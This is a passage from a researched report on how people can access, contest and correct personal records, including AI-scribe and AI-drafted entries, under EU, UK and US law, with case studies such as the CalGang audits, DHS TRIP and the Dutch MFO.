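The recording is the best evidence of what was said in a conversation, but it may be the first item to be deleted. According to an article on the Australian community site Seniors Discount Club, some companies store recordings on overseas servers, while others keep transcripts for only a short time. Short retention has a benefit, since few patients would want a company to store the audio of their appointments for years. But the record holder may have deleted the audio long before the patient reads the note. In Green's case, a stored transcript could have shown whether the scribe had misheard a word or made up the claim.

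Someone who suspects an error should therefore request access quickly and ask the record holder to preserve the recording and drafts in the meantime. If they need the material for a legal claim, Article 18 of the GDPR lets them require the holder to keep data it would otherwise delete. In the UK, deleting data to stop a requester from getting it is a criminal offence, but not if the deletion would have happened anyway, so an automatic 30-day deletion rule can lawfully destroy the evidence.

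The name of the AI system is harder to get than it should be. The GDPR's duty to disclose automated decisions and explain their logic seldom helps because, like the right to contest them, it applies only to decisions that are fully automated. Professional rules can further hide the AI's role. In *Lost in 'transcription'*, an article for Australian doctors, McDonald (2026) explains that once an AI-written note enters the record, it counts as one the clinician has reviewed and approved. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but a patient who reads the note will see only the doctor's name.

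Asking who received the data can get around this. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can normally learn the actual identity of those who received their data. The GDPR's definition of a recipient is broad enough to include a supplier that processes data for the record holder. A patient who asks for recipients by name may therefore find an AI scribe company on the list, even if the clinic never mentioned one.

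US patients have a weaker claim to most of these items. HIPAA lets them see medical and billing records and other material the provider uses to make decisions about people. A signed note clearly qualifies, but a hospital could argue that a recording or draft does not. Patients can also request a list of disclosures under HIPAA, but it leaves out those made for treatment, payment and routine operations, which account for most copies of a medical note.

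### When a record holder can call a request abusive

On 19 March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on abusive requests for access to personal data in a case known as *Brillen Rottler*. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), gives the facts. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of a family-run German optician, and 13 days later asked for access to his data. The optician refused, citing online reports that he systematically signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He insisted that the request was genuine and demanded at least €1,000.

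The Court decided that even a first request can be "excessive", which allows the record holder to refuse it or charge a fee. The record holder has to show that the person made the request to set up a compensation claim, not to learn about the processing of their data and check that it was lawful. A public history of many requests followed by claims can count as evidence. The Court left it to the local court in Arnsberg to decide whether this man's request was abusive.

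This test is unlikely to block someone who suspects a false entry in their case file. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the Court described access as a step towards other rights, including rectification. Requesters don't have to give a reason, but one sentence saying they want to check the record for errors would make an accusation of abuse harder to sustain.

The ruling also gives people some leverage when an organisation refuses access without justification. Reed Smith, a law firm, points out that they can claim compensation for the refusal even if the organisation was processing their data lawfully. They must prove actual harm, and their own conduct must not be its main cause. The Court accepts that uncertainty about whether an organisation has processed their data can count as harm, but they must do more than assert that they are worried.

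In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make it easier for record holders to refuse access requests. The changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Reed Smith quotes wording that would let a record holder refuse people who use their access rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The proposal would also lower the standard of proof for showing that a request is excessive, and treat "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive.

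This could be a problem for people looking for errors they haven't seen. They can't point to the faulty sentence, so they have to ask broadly. Many also ask because they are already in a dispute over a benefit, a job or a child. In a 2023 judgment, *FT v DW*, the Court of Justice held that a dental patient was entitled to a free first copy of the treatment records even though the patient wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. Under the Commission's wording, the dentist would at least have an argument for refusing. A claimant who wants to correct a medical report and also win an appeal has a data protection purpose and another purpose, and the wording doesn't settle which counts.

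*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposal to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the platform's systems matched, priced and rated them, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that under the new rules a company could object that such workers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute. This is a thought experiment by researchers working for a trade union body, and courts might read the new rules more narrowly, but the objection follows quite naturally from the Commission's text.

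The Commission presents the package as simplification and estimates that it will save up to €5 billion by 2029, though that figure covers far more than access requests. In its position paper *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, the European consumer organisation BEUC calls on lawmakers to reject the access restrictions. Reed Smith finds that *Brillen Rottler* made much of the proposal redundant, but still sees a case for legislation because national courts may apply the ruling differently.

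Member states have worked on softer wording. A June draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved closer to the Court's test by requiring the record holder to demonstrate an "abusive intention". It also added an example of abuse, a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". An organisation facing a lawsuit might try to use this example against an opponent who asks for records.

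The draft wasn't approved in June. *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that a group of governments led by Germany asked for more time. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they can't start negotiating the final text until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, according to Turki. In the meantime, record holders in the EU have to follow the existing access rules as the Court interpreted them in *Brillen Rottler*.

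## Records that the law keeps closed to the person

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, rather than the GDPR, governs people's access to records that police and prosecutors keep to investigate crime. Like the GDPR, it gives people a right to see their data, but it lets governments restrict that right much further.

Police intelligence and terrorist watchlists are the clearest examples of closed records. Border databases contain alerts that travellers may discover only when an officer stops them. A bank that reports a customer for suspected money laundering usually breaks the law if it tells the customer. In child protection, a parent may be allowed to read most of a file, but with the name of whoever contacted social services blacked out.

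### The case for secrecy and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep such records closed. A suspect who learns that police are watching him can destroy evidence or warn his friends. Removing an informant's name may not protect her if the file contains a detail that only two people knew. A neighbour who thinks a child is being beaten may stay silent if the father can later find out who called.

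Agencies also have to avoid telling some people that they have no file. If an agency told everyone who wasn't on a watchlist that they weren't listed, anyone who got no answer could infer that they were. US agencies therefore usually refuse to confirm or deny that a person is on the terrorist watchlist.

These reasons are stronger for some items than for others. A date of birth, for example, rarely identifies an informant. The reasons also weaken with time, as investigations end. Governments also change their minds about what needs to be secret. Until January 2025, people in France could check the national register of bank accounts only through the data protection regulator, but now they can do it themselves on the tax authority's website.

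Errors in a secret record are hard to catch because the people who can read it usually don't know whether it is true, and the person it describes can't see it. A man knows whether he went to a certain meeting, but an analyst who reads about it three years later has only the file.

### What auditors found in California's gang database

Unsupported entries can build up in a closed record, as they did in CalGang, a database in which California police share intelligence on suspected gang members. Police could generally enter anyone who met two of ten criteria, such as having gang tattoos or associating with known members. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) compared the entries for 100 people, made by four agencies, with field notes, arrest reports and other source documents. It found inadequate support for including 13 of the people, and for 131 of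 the 563 criteria (23%) recorded across all 100.

One man was in the database partly because he had supposedly admitted to gang membership when he arrived at a county jail. According to the jail's record of the interview, he said he was not currently a member and asked not to be housed with that gang. In nine other entries, police listed an arrest for a gang-type offence, but the auditors could find no arrest.

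People made these mistakes without AI. The auditors thought one cause was that office staff often typed in the entries instead of the officers who had made the observations. AI systems now do similar work when they turn a narrative into coded fields.

The auditors also ran a computer check on the whole database and found 42 people who were supposedly less than a year old when police entered them, including 28 entered for "admitting to being gang members". More than 250 people had deletion dates over a century away, although the limit was five years unless police added new evidence.

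The auditors found at least four appeal cases in which an expert opinion about gang membership drew on CalGang, even though police officials told them that being listed in CalGang had little effect on anyone because the database only pointed to other documents. Three agencies also admitted using it to screen job applicants or military recruits.

### Notices, removal requests and audits

Since 2014, California police have had to notify minors and their parents before adding a minor to a shared gang database. Los Angeles and Santa Ana police failed to do this properly for 94 of the 129 minors whose records the California State Auditor reviewed. The letters they did send gave no specific reasons, so some parents replied with character references from school principals and church leaders, which can't show, for instance, that a clerk recorded an arrest that never happened.

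Los Angeles received five challenges concerning 381 minors and removed nobody, while Santa Ana received 19 concerning 140 minors and removed seven. Santa Ana sent parents a new letter each time police updated a child's record, which probably explains why more of them objected.

The notice rule had a larger effect on what police recorded. The number of minors added across the state fell by 48% between 2013 and 2014, and two of the four agencies stopped adding them. A sergeant at one of them cited the paperwork and parents who refuse to believe their children are in gangs. Some of the missing entries would presumably have been correct, so the fall does not measure errors avoided.

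California later extended the notices to adults. People can now ask whether they are in CalGang, request removal and petition a court if police refuse. The state's Department of Justice took over the database in 2018 and audits samples of it.

A single complaint can still expose a much larger problem. According to the Los Angeles police, a mother in the San Fernando Valley received a notice about her son in early 2019 and told a supervisor it was wrong. The supervisor compared the officer's paperwork with body-camera video and found they didn't match. LAist (2020) reported that by July 2020, prosecutors had charged three officers with falsifying records and more than 20 others were under investigation. The state's attorney general blocked access to every entry from the Los Angeles police, which made up nearly a quarter of the almost 80,000 names in the system.

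Few people have used the newer rights. The table gives figures from the California Department of Justice for each year ending September 30.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the end of the period | 19,146 | 13,691 |
| Records added | 1,956 | 1,600 |
| Removal requests | 15 | 25 |
| Removal requests granted | 4 | 4 |
| Court petitions decided | 0 | 0 |
| Records deleted because their time ran out | 6,743 | 7,137 |
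| Records in the state's audit sample | 670 | 750 |
| Sampled records that failed | 15 | 15 |

Over the two years, removal requests led police to delete eight records. The state's auditors found 30 records that failed their audit, in samples covering a small part of the database. The auditors also check whether each listed gang still qualifies as a gang, and 365 did not. Police have to delete those gangs and their members from the system. Someone wrongly listed as a member could hardly have shown that the gang no longer met the legal definition.

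There may be few requests partly because the records have improved. About 2% of the sampled records failed, compared with 13 of the 100 people in 2016, although the newer audits concentrate on entries made under stricter rules that took effect in 2020. If 2% of all records had similar faults in September 2024, roughly 270 records would have been faulty, and four were removed on request that year.

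The same reports also indicate how often police need secrecy. In the year that agencies added 1,600 records, they told the California Department of Justice that they had withheld a notice five times, four times to protect an investigation and once for a minor's safety. This count probably understates the need, because police can avoid sending a notice by leaving a suspect out of CalGang. Even so, such a low count is hard to reconcile with the idea that telling people about intelligence entries would usually ruin an investigation.

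### Indirect access in the EU

If the police refuse someone access to their data, Article 17 of the Law Enforcement Directive lets that person ask a regulator to exercise their rights for them. The regulator can demand all the personal data the police are processing and any other information it needs. It checks whether the processing is lawful, including whether the data are accurate, and can order the police to correct or erase them. It must then tell the person "at least" that it has carried out the necessary checks, and that they can go to court.

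A Belgian case shows how little a person can learn when a regulator checks the data for them. In 2016 a man known as BA applied for security clearance to help set up an event in Brussels. The authorities refused because police data indicated that he had taken part in ten demonstrations since 2007. In February 2020 his lawyer asked the Belgian police regulator for access to the data. The regulator replied in June that it had made the necessary checks and that, "if necessary", the data had been amended or erased. It said Belgian law didn't allow it to add anything.

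BA therefore didn't know whether the entries had been wrong or whether they were still there. He was also best placed to say which demonstrations he had attended.

The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains v Organe de contrôle de l'information policière* (2023). The judges held that a regulator's decision to close its check is legally binding, so the person must be able to challenge it in court. They upheld the minimal reply but said governments can't require it in every case. National law should leave the regulator some freedom to talk confidentially with the police and then decide whether it can safely tell the person the result, at least in brief.

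If the reply must stay minimal, a court must be able to examine the regulator's reasons and evidence, including the reasons the police recorded for refusing access. This gives the person a second independent review. But BA would still have to decide whether to sue without knowing whether the regulator had found anything, and the judge might know no more than the regulator about where BA was on a given day.

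The French regulator, CNIL, received 6,999 requests for indirect access in 2025, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Almost half (45.7%) were about the Schengen Information System, a European database that gives border guards and police alerts on people and objects. Another 15.2% were about the main police file on past criminal cases. CNIL closed 32,262 requests, but 27,492 of them concerned the bank account register, which it no longer handles. For all the other files, it closed 4,770 requests and received about 6,600, so the queue for those files probably grew.

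The report doesn't give the number of requests that led to a correction, which is needed to judge whether indirect access works. The workload is also unlikely to shrink. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, warned that the growing number of large EU databases may make it harder for people to exercise their rights. Most regulators still don't have enough money or staff, according to the EDPB (2026).

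### Traveller redress in the United States

US law requires the Department of Homeland Security to offer a "timely and fair process" to people who believe it wrongly identified them as a threat and therefore delayed them or kept them off a flight. The department set up its Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, DHS TRIP, in 2007. Travellers fill in an online form and prove their identity. If the problem may involve the terrorist watchlist, staff pass the request to the Threat Screening Center, which is run by the FBI and maintains the list. The center consults the agency that nominated the person and decides whether to keep, change or remove the entry.

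The traveller then gets a letter, which may say that the department has made any necessary changes to their records but usually doesn't reveal whether they were on the watchlist. The letter may include a redress number to enter when booking flights, so that airport security staff don't confuse them with someone else again.

Most people who apply have a problem that does not come from the watchlist. In GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), auditors working for Congress counted roughly 20,000 requests from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned someone who was on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. Many of the other applicants had been randomly selected for screening.

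Of those 289 people, 21 had been mistaken for someone else, and the other 268 were on the list. The agencies removed 88 of them and moved nine to a less restrictive category, so the request helped more than a third of those listed. Some of those entries may have been correct at first and become outdated, for example because the person had cut ties with a suspect. But the center is also supposed to review entries on US persons regularly, and the 88 people were still listed when they applied.

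The program seems best suited to mistaken identity, because travellers can prove who they are with a passport but can't answer an allegation they haven't seen. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a report by Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, similarly criticises the process for not giving people information they can act on.

Americans on the No Fly List have more recourse. After a first request, they can ask for confirmation that they are on the list and, where possible, for the reasons. They can then submit evidence, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision or sends the case back. Nine people asked for this information in the period that GAO studied. One came off the list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended.

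The agencies had no overall deadline for handling watchlist requests, and GAO recommended that they set one. In August 2025, 23 of GAO's 24 recommendations on the watchlist were still open. A lawsuit may get attention sooner, because when someone who has applied to DHS TRIP also sues, the center gives the relevant agencies ten days to report anything that might change the person's status.

### Privacy Act exemptions and special advocates

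Outside the travel system, Americans have no real equivalent to indirect access. The Privacy Act lets an agency exempt whole systems of records by publishing a rule with its reasons. For agencies that mainly enforce criminal law, the exemption can remove people's rights to see and amend their records, as well as the agency's duty to keep those records accurate enough to be fair. In 2003 the Justice Department exempted the FBI's National Crime Information Center from that accuracy duty, although police across the country use it to check people they stop.

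The Act allows more access to investigative files at other agencies. If a record deprives someone of a federal right or benefit they would otherwise have had, they can generally see it, except for anything that would identify a confidential source. This could help a claimant whose payments stopped because of a fraud flag, if they knew the flag was the reason. There appears to be no published count of the corrections these exemptions prevent. Departments' inspectors general can look into complaints about the watchlist, but they don't provide redress to the complainant.

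In some immigration and national security cases, Britain and Canada use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who read the secret evidence and challenge it in a closed hearing on the person's behalf. In Britain, once advocates have read the evidence, they normally can't discuss the case with the person unless the court allows it. An advocate who notices that two intelligence reports contradict each other would normally need the court's permission to ask the person which one is right.

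Courts have tried to reduce this problem by requiring the government to disclose the gist of its case. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. Someone told that they attended a training camp in the summer of 2004, for example, may be able to respond with a payslip from that summer. Special advocates work only in court proceedings, so most people who suspect that a closed file is wrong cannot use one. Nobody seems to publish how many records change as a result of special advocates' work.

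### What reviewers need when AI wrote the record

Regulators, auditors and special advocates all start with the file. If an AI system wrote its earliest document, checking later entries against that document may only confirm a fabrication.

In the Australian police test of Draft One, one draft contained a false threat. If an officer had signed that draft and an analyst had copied the threat into an intelligence file as a warning about violence, the warning would have matched the police report. A regulator comparing the two would have had to check the video to find the error.

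The California auditors' method had the same limit. They generally accepted what officers had written in the source documents and rejected a criterion only if those documents didn't support it. This was a reasonable way to catch data entry mistakes, and it caught many, but it would have missed a fabricated sentence or a lie in an arrest report. The Los Angeles supervisor found the false gang entry by reviewing the video.

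For an AI-written entry, a reviewer therefore needs the recording or original statement and, if the police kept them, the AI's first draft and the edit history. For an inference such as "likely gang associate", the reviewer needs a list of the facts behind it to check each one. If a system matched two records, the reviewer should see both in full, with the details the software compared and any that conflicted.

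Some of the material needed to check an entry may be gone by the time anyone asks. CalGang keeps an adult's entry for five years, or longer if police add new evidence, while many police forces delete routine body-camera video much sooner. When a reviewer can't establish whether a disputed item is accurate, the Law Enforcement Directive requires police to restrict its use. Restricting the item is better than sending a letter that says the checks are complete, but it depends on the reviewer admitting that a matching report doesn't prove the item is accurate.

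Reviewers could also ask the person for a list of past addresses, jobs and trips abroad, without saying which one matters, and compare the answers with the file. A question about ten years of addresses reveals very little. A guilty person might lie, so the reviewer would have to verify anything important, but the answers would at least bring in facts from outside the police's own paperwork.

No public case yet appears to show an AI fabrication in a closed intelligence file or watchlist. This is weak evidence that no such fabrications exist, because the people who could recognise one can't see the files.

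For comparison, errors in automated citizenship checks are easier to see. US states can send voter lists to SAVE, a federal system that matches people's details against immigration and Social Security records. Those records can be out of date for people who have become citizens. In autumn 2025, after Texas used SAVE to flag registered voters as potential noncitizens, county officials found some who had already proved their citizenship to the state agency that issues driving licences. The officials found these errors because that agency had better documents and the voters' names weren't secret. SAVE's errors needn't involve AI, but an AI system that relied on the same outdated records could make the same mistake.

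## Asking for a correction and proving the record wrong

A short email is usually enough to ask for a correction. The GDPR doesn't require any particular form, while HIPAA lets a hospital insist on a written request that gives a reason. In either case, the person should quote the disputed sentence, explain what is wrong with it and propose a replacement, because a record holder can't check a bare complaint that "the notes are full of mistakes."

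### Four procedures compared

| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR | US Privacy Act | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must respond | Companies and most public bodies | Companies and most public bodies | Federal agencies | Most healthcare providers, and health insurers |
| Deadline | One month, or three if the request is complex | One month, or three if the request is complex | Acknowledge within 10 working days, then decide "promptly" | 60 days, plus one extension of 30 |
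| Main grounds for refusal | Data are accurate; request is unfounded or excessive; legal exemption | Same as EU | Record is accurate, relevant, timely and complete; exempt system | Record is accurate and complete; someone else created it; patient has no right to see it |
| Challenge to a refusal | Regulator or court | Record holder's complaints process, regulator or court | Review within the agency, then federal court | Complaint to the provider or the US health department |
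| Statement of disagreement | Only a right to complete incomplete data | Same, but the regulator recommends a note on file | Yes, after a failed review | Yes, after a refusal |
| Limits on use during the dispute | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | None | None |

The Privacy Act's ten-day limit applies only to acknowledging a request, so a decision can take much longer. If the agency refuses, the person can ask for a review, which should take no more than 30 working days unless the head of the agency extends that period for good cause. A federal court can then consider the dispute afresh and order the agency to amend the record.

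Patients can't sue under HIPAA, so if a hospital refuses to correct a record, their main outside option is a complaint to the health department. A provider can also refuse because somebody else created the entry. Suppose a hospital's AI scribe invents a diagnosis and a family doctor files a hospital letter that repeats it. The family doctor can send the patient back to the hospital, unless the patient has good reason to believe the hospital can no longer act on the request, for example because it has closed.

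Even a successful HIPAA request may leave the false sentence in the chart. The provider only has to identify the affected entries and attach the amendment or link to it. A later reader may need the original sentence to know what a doctor saw when choosing a treatment, but a hurried clinician can read the error and miss the correction.

Since 19 June 2026, record holders in the UK have had to make it easy for people to complain to them, for example with an online form. They have 30 days to acknowledge a complaint, and must then look into it and report the outcome without undue delay, though the law sets no deadline for this. People can also complain to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

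Nelsons' *Rectification Of Inaccuracies Within Medical Records*, a law firm's account of a tribunal case, reports that the ICO can require an NHS trust to fix a plain error such as a wrong date of birth, but not to change a medical opinion. The judge also confirmed that the tribunal can't overturn the ICO's conclusion on a complaint. Someone who disagrees with that conclusion can still take the record holder to court, which costs more and takes longer.

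### Limiting the use of a disputed item

A wrong item can do harm during the month or more that a record holder spends checking it. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who contests the accuracy of an item can demand that the record holder restrict its use in the meantime. The holder can still store the item, but can otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest. The UK has the same rule.

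Few people know about the Article 18 right to have the use of an entry restricted while it is checked. A request for correction doesn't clearly trigger this right, so it is best to ask for both in the same message. A benefit claimant could write, "Please correct this entry and restrict its use under Article 18 until you have checked it."

The exceptions are reasonable but wide. If a father disputes a note that he threatened his child, the council can probably still rely on the note to protect the child. A patient may want a doctor to keep using most of a disputed note, and can consent to that. In practice, a records system may also have no way of hiding one sentence. The methods suggested in the GDPR, such as moving the data to another system or blocking users' access to it, are easier to apply to a whole document.

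The restriction lasts until the data controller has determined whether the data is accurate, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)*. The record holder therefore decides when the restriction ends. If a council concludes after three weeks that its note is accurate, it must tell the person before lifting the restriction, but it doesn't have to wait for a regulator to look at the complaint.

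### What a statement of disagreement can do

US law is clearer than EU law about a person's right to attach a statement of disagreement after a correction request is refused. Under the Privacy Act, an agency must mark the disputed part of the record and include the statement whenever it later discloses that part. HIPAA requires providers to include the statement, or an accurate summary of it, with later disclosures of the disputed information. Providers may limit the statement's length and add a rebuttal, but they must give the patient a copy of the rebuttal.

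Article 16 of the GDPR lets people complete incomplete data with a "supplementary statement", but it doesn't plainly entitle them to attach an objection to data that the record holder considers complete and correct. In the UK, the ICO says it is good practice to note the challenge and the reasons for it. Cumbria Police, an English force, calls such a note a "disputed information marker" and offers to help people write it. *Accessing my personal information*, from the mental health charity Mind, advises patients that they can't force a provider to remove a medical opinion, but can ask for a note that they disagree with it and complain to the ICO if the provider refuses.

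Gloucestershire County Council promises in *Can my request be refused?* to add the person's view to a social care record beside the professional's, so that both are available for later decisions. This helps later readers when there is a real disagreement, such as when a social worker thinks a flat is unsafe for a toddler and the mother thinks it is fine. But it works badly for a fabrication. A note that says "the patient denies ever using psychedelic mushrooms" still associates her with drugs, and might make a reader more suspicious than before.

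Häuselmann and Custers are also sceptical. They discuss a proposal by Ausloos, Veale and Mahieu to keep both versions when the record holder has good reasons to disagree with the person. They object that nobody knows what a supplementary statement obliges the record holder to do. A benefits officer could read the statement, ignore it and arguably break no rule. An AI system that summarises the file might leave it out. A statement of disagreement is worth having when the alternative is nothing, but people shouldn't accept one in place of a correction when they can show that the item is false.

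### Errors spread across several agencies

These procedures assume that one organisation holds the error. In government, one office often takes an address or marital status from another office's register, and each can tell the person to ask the other. The Netherlands set up a national contact point for such cases in 2021, the Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties (MFO). RvIG, the identity data agency that runs the MFO, tells people in its leaflet *Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties* (2023) to contact the responsible organisation first and to turn to the MFO if that fails.

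MFO staff investigate the report, contact the agencies involved and tell the person what they have done. According to the Dutch IT news site Computable, they also try to stop fines and payment reminders until the problem is solved, and they help when an agency has misinterpreted correct data. Help with misinterpretation is unusual, because the right to rectification doesn't cover it.

A central office can help trace the cause of an error that affects several people. In one case, a municipal employee noticed that several residents had received the same letter from the national benefits office, which said they no longer qualified for an allowance. The employee told the MFO, which contacted the benefits office. The benefits office had wrongly processed a message about a change in municipal boundaries, and its system treated residents as if they had moved when they had not. Each resident could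 have proved where they lived, but would have had little chance of discovering the cause of the error.

The case comes from the explanatory notes to the Dutch government's *Wijziging van de Wet digitale overheid*, a draft bill that would give the MFO a firmer legal basis. The notes also contain some of the few published figures on how correction requests end. The MFO received 1,152 reports in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2021. It could confirm an error in a government register in about 30% of them, or roughly 350. Some of the other reports presumably came from people who misunderstood a correct entry, but the MFO often lacks the information to establish what happened, so an unconfirmed report may still be right.

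The MFO can't look people up in the national population register, although many agencies take their data from there. It also relies on the consent of the person making the report, so it has difficulty handling information about anyone else. The bill would remove many such obstacles, but it wouldn't let the MFO order a correction, and agencies would remain responsible for their own records. The Dutch interior ministry had earlier commissioned research into a correction office with the power to force changes.

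*Evaluatie Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties*, by the Dutch research firm Panteia, found that people who used the MFO were mostly positive about its staff and that agencies cooperated well. It also found that few people had heard of the MFO, and warned that it might not have enough staff if more did. Agencies may cooperate less willingly when a correction would cost them money or expose a faulty AI system. Even so, other countries could copy the MFO fairly cheaply, and it suits AI errors because one bad summary can end up in several agencies' files.

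### What makes a record accurate

In *Nowak*, the 2017 exam case described earlier, the Court of Justice judged accuracy by the purpose of the data, so the candidate couldn't use the right to rectification to change his wrong answers. The Court said an exam record would be inaccurate if, for example, someone mixed up two scripts and credited a candidate with another's answers, some pages were lost, or the examiner's comments didn't record what the examiner thought of the answers.

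Regulators and record holders are reluctant to alter a professional's opinion, and a signed note looks like one even when an AI wrote it. But if a doctor said "possibly asthma" and the AI wrote "asthma", the note misreports the doctor's opinion. The patient can then ask for a correction without disputing the doctor's medical judgment.

By the same reasoning, a mistaken diagnosis can belong in a record. The ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected* gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses an illness and later finds that the patient doesn't have it. The record should probably keep both the first diagnosis and the final findings, because together they give an accurate history of the treatment. This argument is much weaker when an AI system invented the diagnosis, since no doctor held that opinion. But if somebody prescribed a drug because of the invented entry, the record should keep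 enough of it to explain the prescription.

### The evidence a record holder can demand

The GDPR doesn't specify how much proof a person has to supply. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest answer so far in *Deldits* (13 March 2025). VP, an Iranian transgender man, received refugee status in Hungary in 2014 after submitting medical certificates about his gender identity. The asylum authority accepted his gender identity as the basis for his claim but registered him as female. When he asked for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because he hadn't proved that he had undergone gender reassignment surgery.

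The Court applied the purpose test from *Nowak*. If the register recorded gender to identify people, the entry should apparently reflect the gender VP lived in, and it seemed to have been wrong from the start. A national authority that keeps a public register has to correct inaccurate data of this kind. The lack of a procedure in Hungarian law for recognising a change of gender did not excuse Hungary from that duty.

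The Court held that a record holder may ask for the "relevant and sufficient evidence" that it can reasonably require in the circumstances. The Court rejected the demand for proof of surgery because it restricted the right to rectification without any basis in legislation, violated the core of the rights to bodily integrity and private life, and was unnecessary, since a medical certificate could be enough.

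The first reason applies well beyond gender. An authority can't set a demanding standard of proof through office practice alone, because a rule that makes the right harder to use is a restriction and needs a basis in law. A benefits agency that accepted corrections only with a notarised statement, for example, would be open to this objection. The case also shows that the best evidence is sometimes in the record holder's own files, since the Hungarian authority had held VP's certificates for years.

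Under a purpose test, the parties can still dispute what a record is for. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, a transgender woman relied on *Deldits* to seek a change in another Hungarian register. She argued that it recorded "sex", not "sex at birth", and should match how she lived. A lower court and then Hungary's supreme court rejected her claim. A record holder in an ordinary dispute can similarly argue, for example, that a hospital note's purpose is to record what the clinician signed, whether or not it is true. That would make almost any signed note accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's remark about comments that misreport an examiner's view.

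### The holder's duty and the person's burden

EU law seems to put the burden of proof on both sides. Article 5 of the GDPR requires record holders to keep personal data accurate and to be able to show that they do. Yet *Deldits* lets record holders ask the person seeking a correction for evidence that an item is wrong.

The two rules have different requirements. A regulator investigating a hospital's AI scribe can ask the hospital to show that it tested the software and checked the notes. The hospital might show this and still have one patient's false diagnosis on file, and a patient who wants that diagnosis changed has to give the hospital some reason to doubt it. In the Australian doll case, by contrast, the regulator found a breach of the accuracy duty although no parent had asked for a correction.

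American law has a similar split. The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep the records they use for decisions accurate enough to be fair, but courts generally expect a person who sues to amend a record to prove the error.

In practice, the person's burden often weighs more, because the record holder decides first and can simply say that it is satisfied with the entry. People can rely on both rules at once by presenting their own evidence and asking what the record holder checked, against which source, and whether that source still exists. A reply that the clinician signed the note shows who was responsible for it, but not that anyone verified the disputed sentence.

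### Three problems with inferences

Proof is hardest when an AI system inferred the disputed item. Häuselmann and Custers conclude from European and national case law that people must supply objectively verifiable evidence to get a record changed. They wrote before the *Deldits* judgment, which refers to reasonable evidence, a standard that may prove more flexible. Someone with a wrong date of birth can meet either standard with a birth certificate, but inferred data raise three problems.

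They call the first the verifiability problem. A prediction concerns something that hasn't happened yet, so there is no fact to compare it with. If a system labels a tenant "likely to fall into arrears", she can't prove today that she will pay next year. A year of punctual payments wouldn't disprove the score either, because a person with a 20% risk of missing a payment will probably not miss one.

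The objectivity problem that Häuselmann and Custers describe concerns states that only the person experiences, such as emotions. Suppose software infers from a father's voice that he was angry during a call with a caseworker. He can reply that he was frightened, but he can't produce a document that proves it. Being produced by a machine doesn't make the software's version reliable. Häuselmann and Custers cite a test in which eight commercial systems that infer emotions from faces were between 48% and 62% accurate.

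The third is the awareness problem. People can't contest an inference they don't know about, and the notices described earlier may name only categories of data.

Scholars disagree about whether the right to rectification covers inferences. Wachter and Mittelstadt have argued that the Court's case law excludes opinions and assessments. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, one of the Court's advisers suggested that people could correct the data behind a credit score, which would leave out the score itself. Häuselmann and Custers object that Article 16 covers all inaccurate personal data, and that *Nowak* extended the term to opinions and assessments about a person. Their reading fits the text better, but it leaves open how someone could prove a score wrong.

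### Four AI-written entries

Other medical records can help disprove a diagnosis that no doctor made. For the London patient's type 2 diabetes, the original hospital letter would show whether anyone there had diagnosed it, and a normal blood sugar test would make it implausible. Depression is harder to rule out because no laboratory test can show that someone never had it. But a real diagnosis usually leaves traces, such as a consultation, a prescription or a referral, and the absence of all of these from the file is evidence against it. The patient should also ask the clinician who signed the note whether they made the diagnosis. If the clinician says no, the record holder can't defend the entry as a medical opinion. Losing the recording matters less for this kind of error because letters and test results usually survive.

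It is harder for people to prove they never said something once the recording is gone. They can also easily prove the wrong fact, showing that a statement in the record is false rather than that they never made it. In Rebecca Green's case, a drug test might have supported her claim that she didn't take psychedelic mushrooms, but it couldn't show what she had told her urologist, as the audio could. Without the audio, the next best evidence is the AI's first draft, the clinician's own rough notes, the recollection of anyone else in the room, or a message the person sent the same day.

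The clinician's memory also counts, but less than it may seem, because a doctor who has reread a fluent note may remember the note better than the conversation. A complaint made soon after the visit deserves extra weight, since the clinician can still remember the conversation and the person often has no dispute to win yet. The record holder doesn't have to find out how an error arose before correcting it. Green's urologist changed the letter without ever finding out.

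If nobody can establish what was said, the rules for police require them to restrict the item, but the GDPR is less clear. Article 18 provides for a restriction only while the record holder checks accuracy, and has no rule for an inconclusive check. Many holders will probably keep the disputed sentence and offer to add a note.

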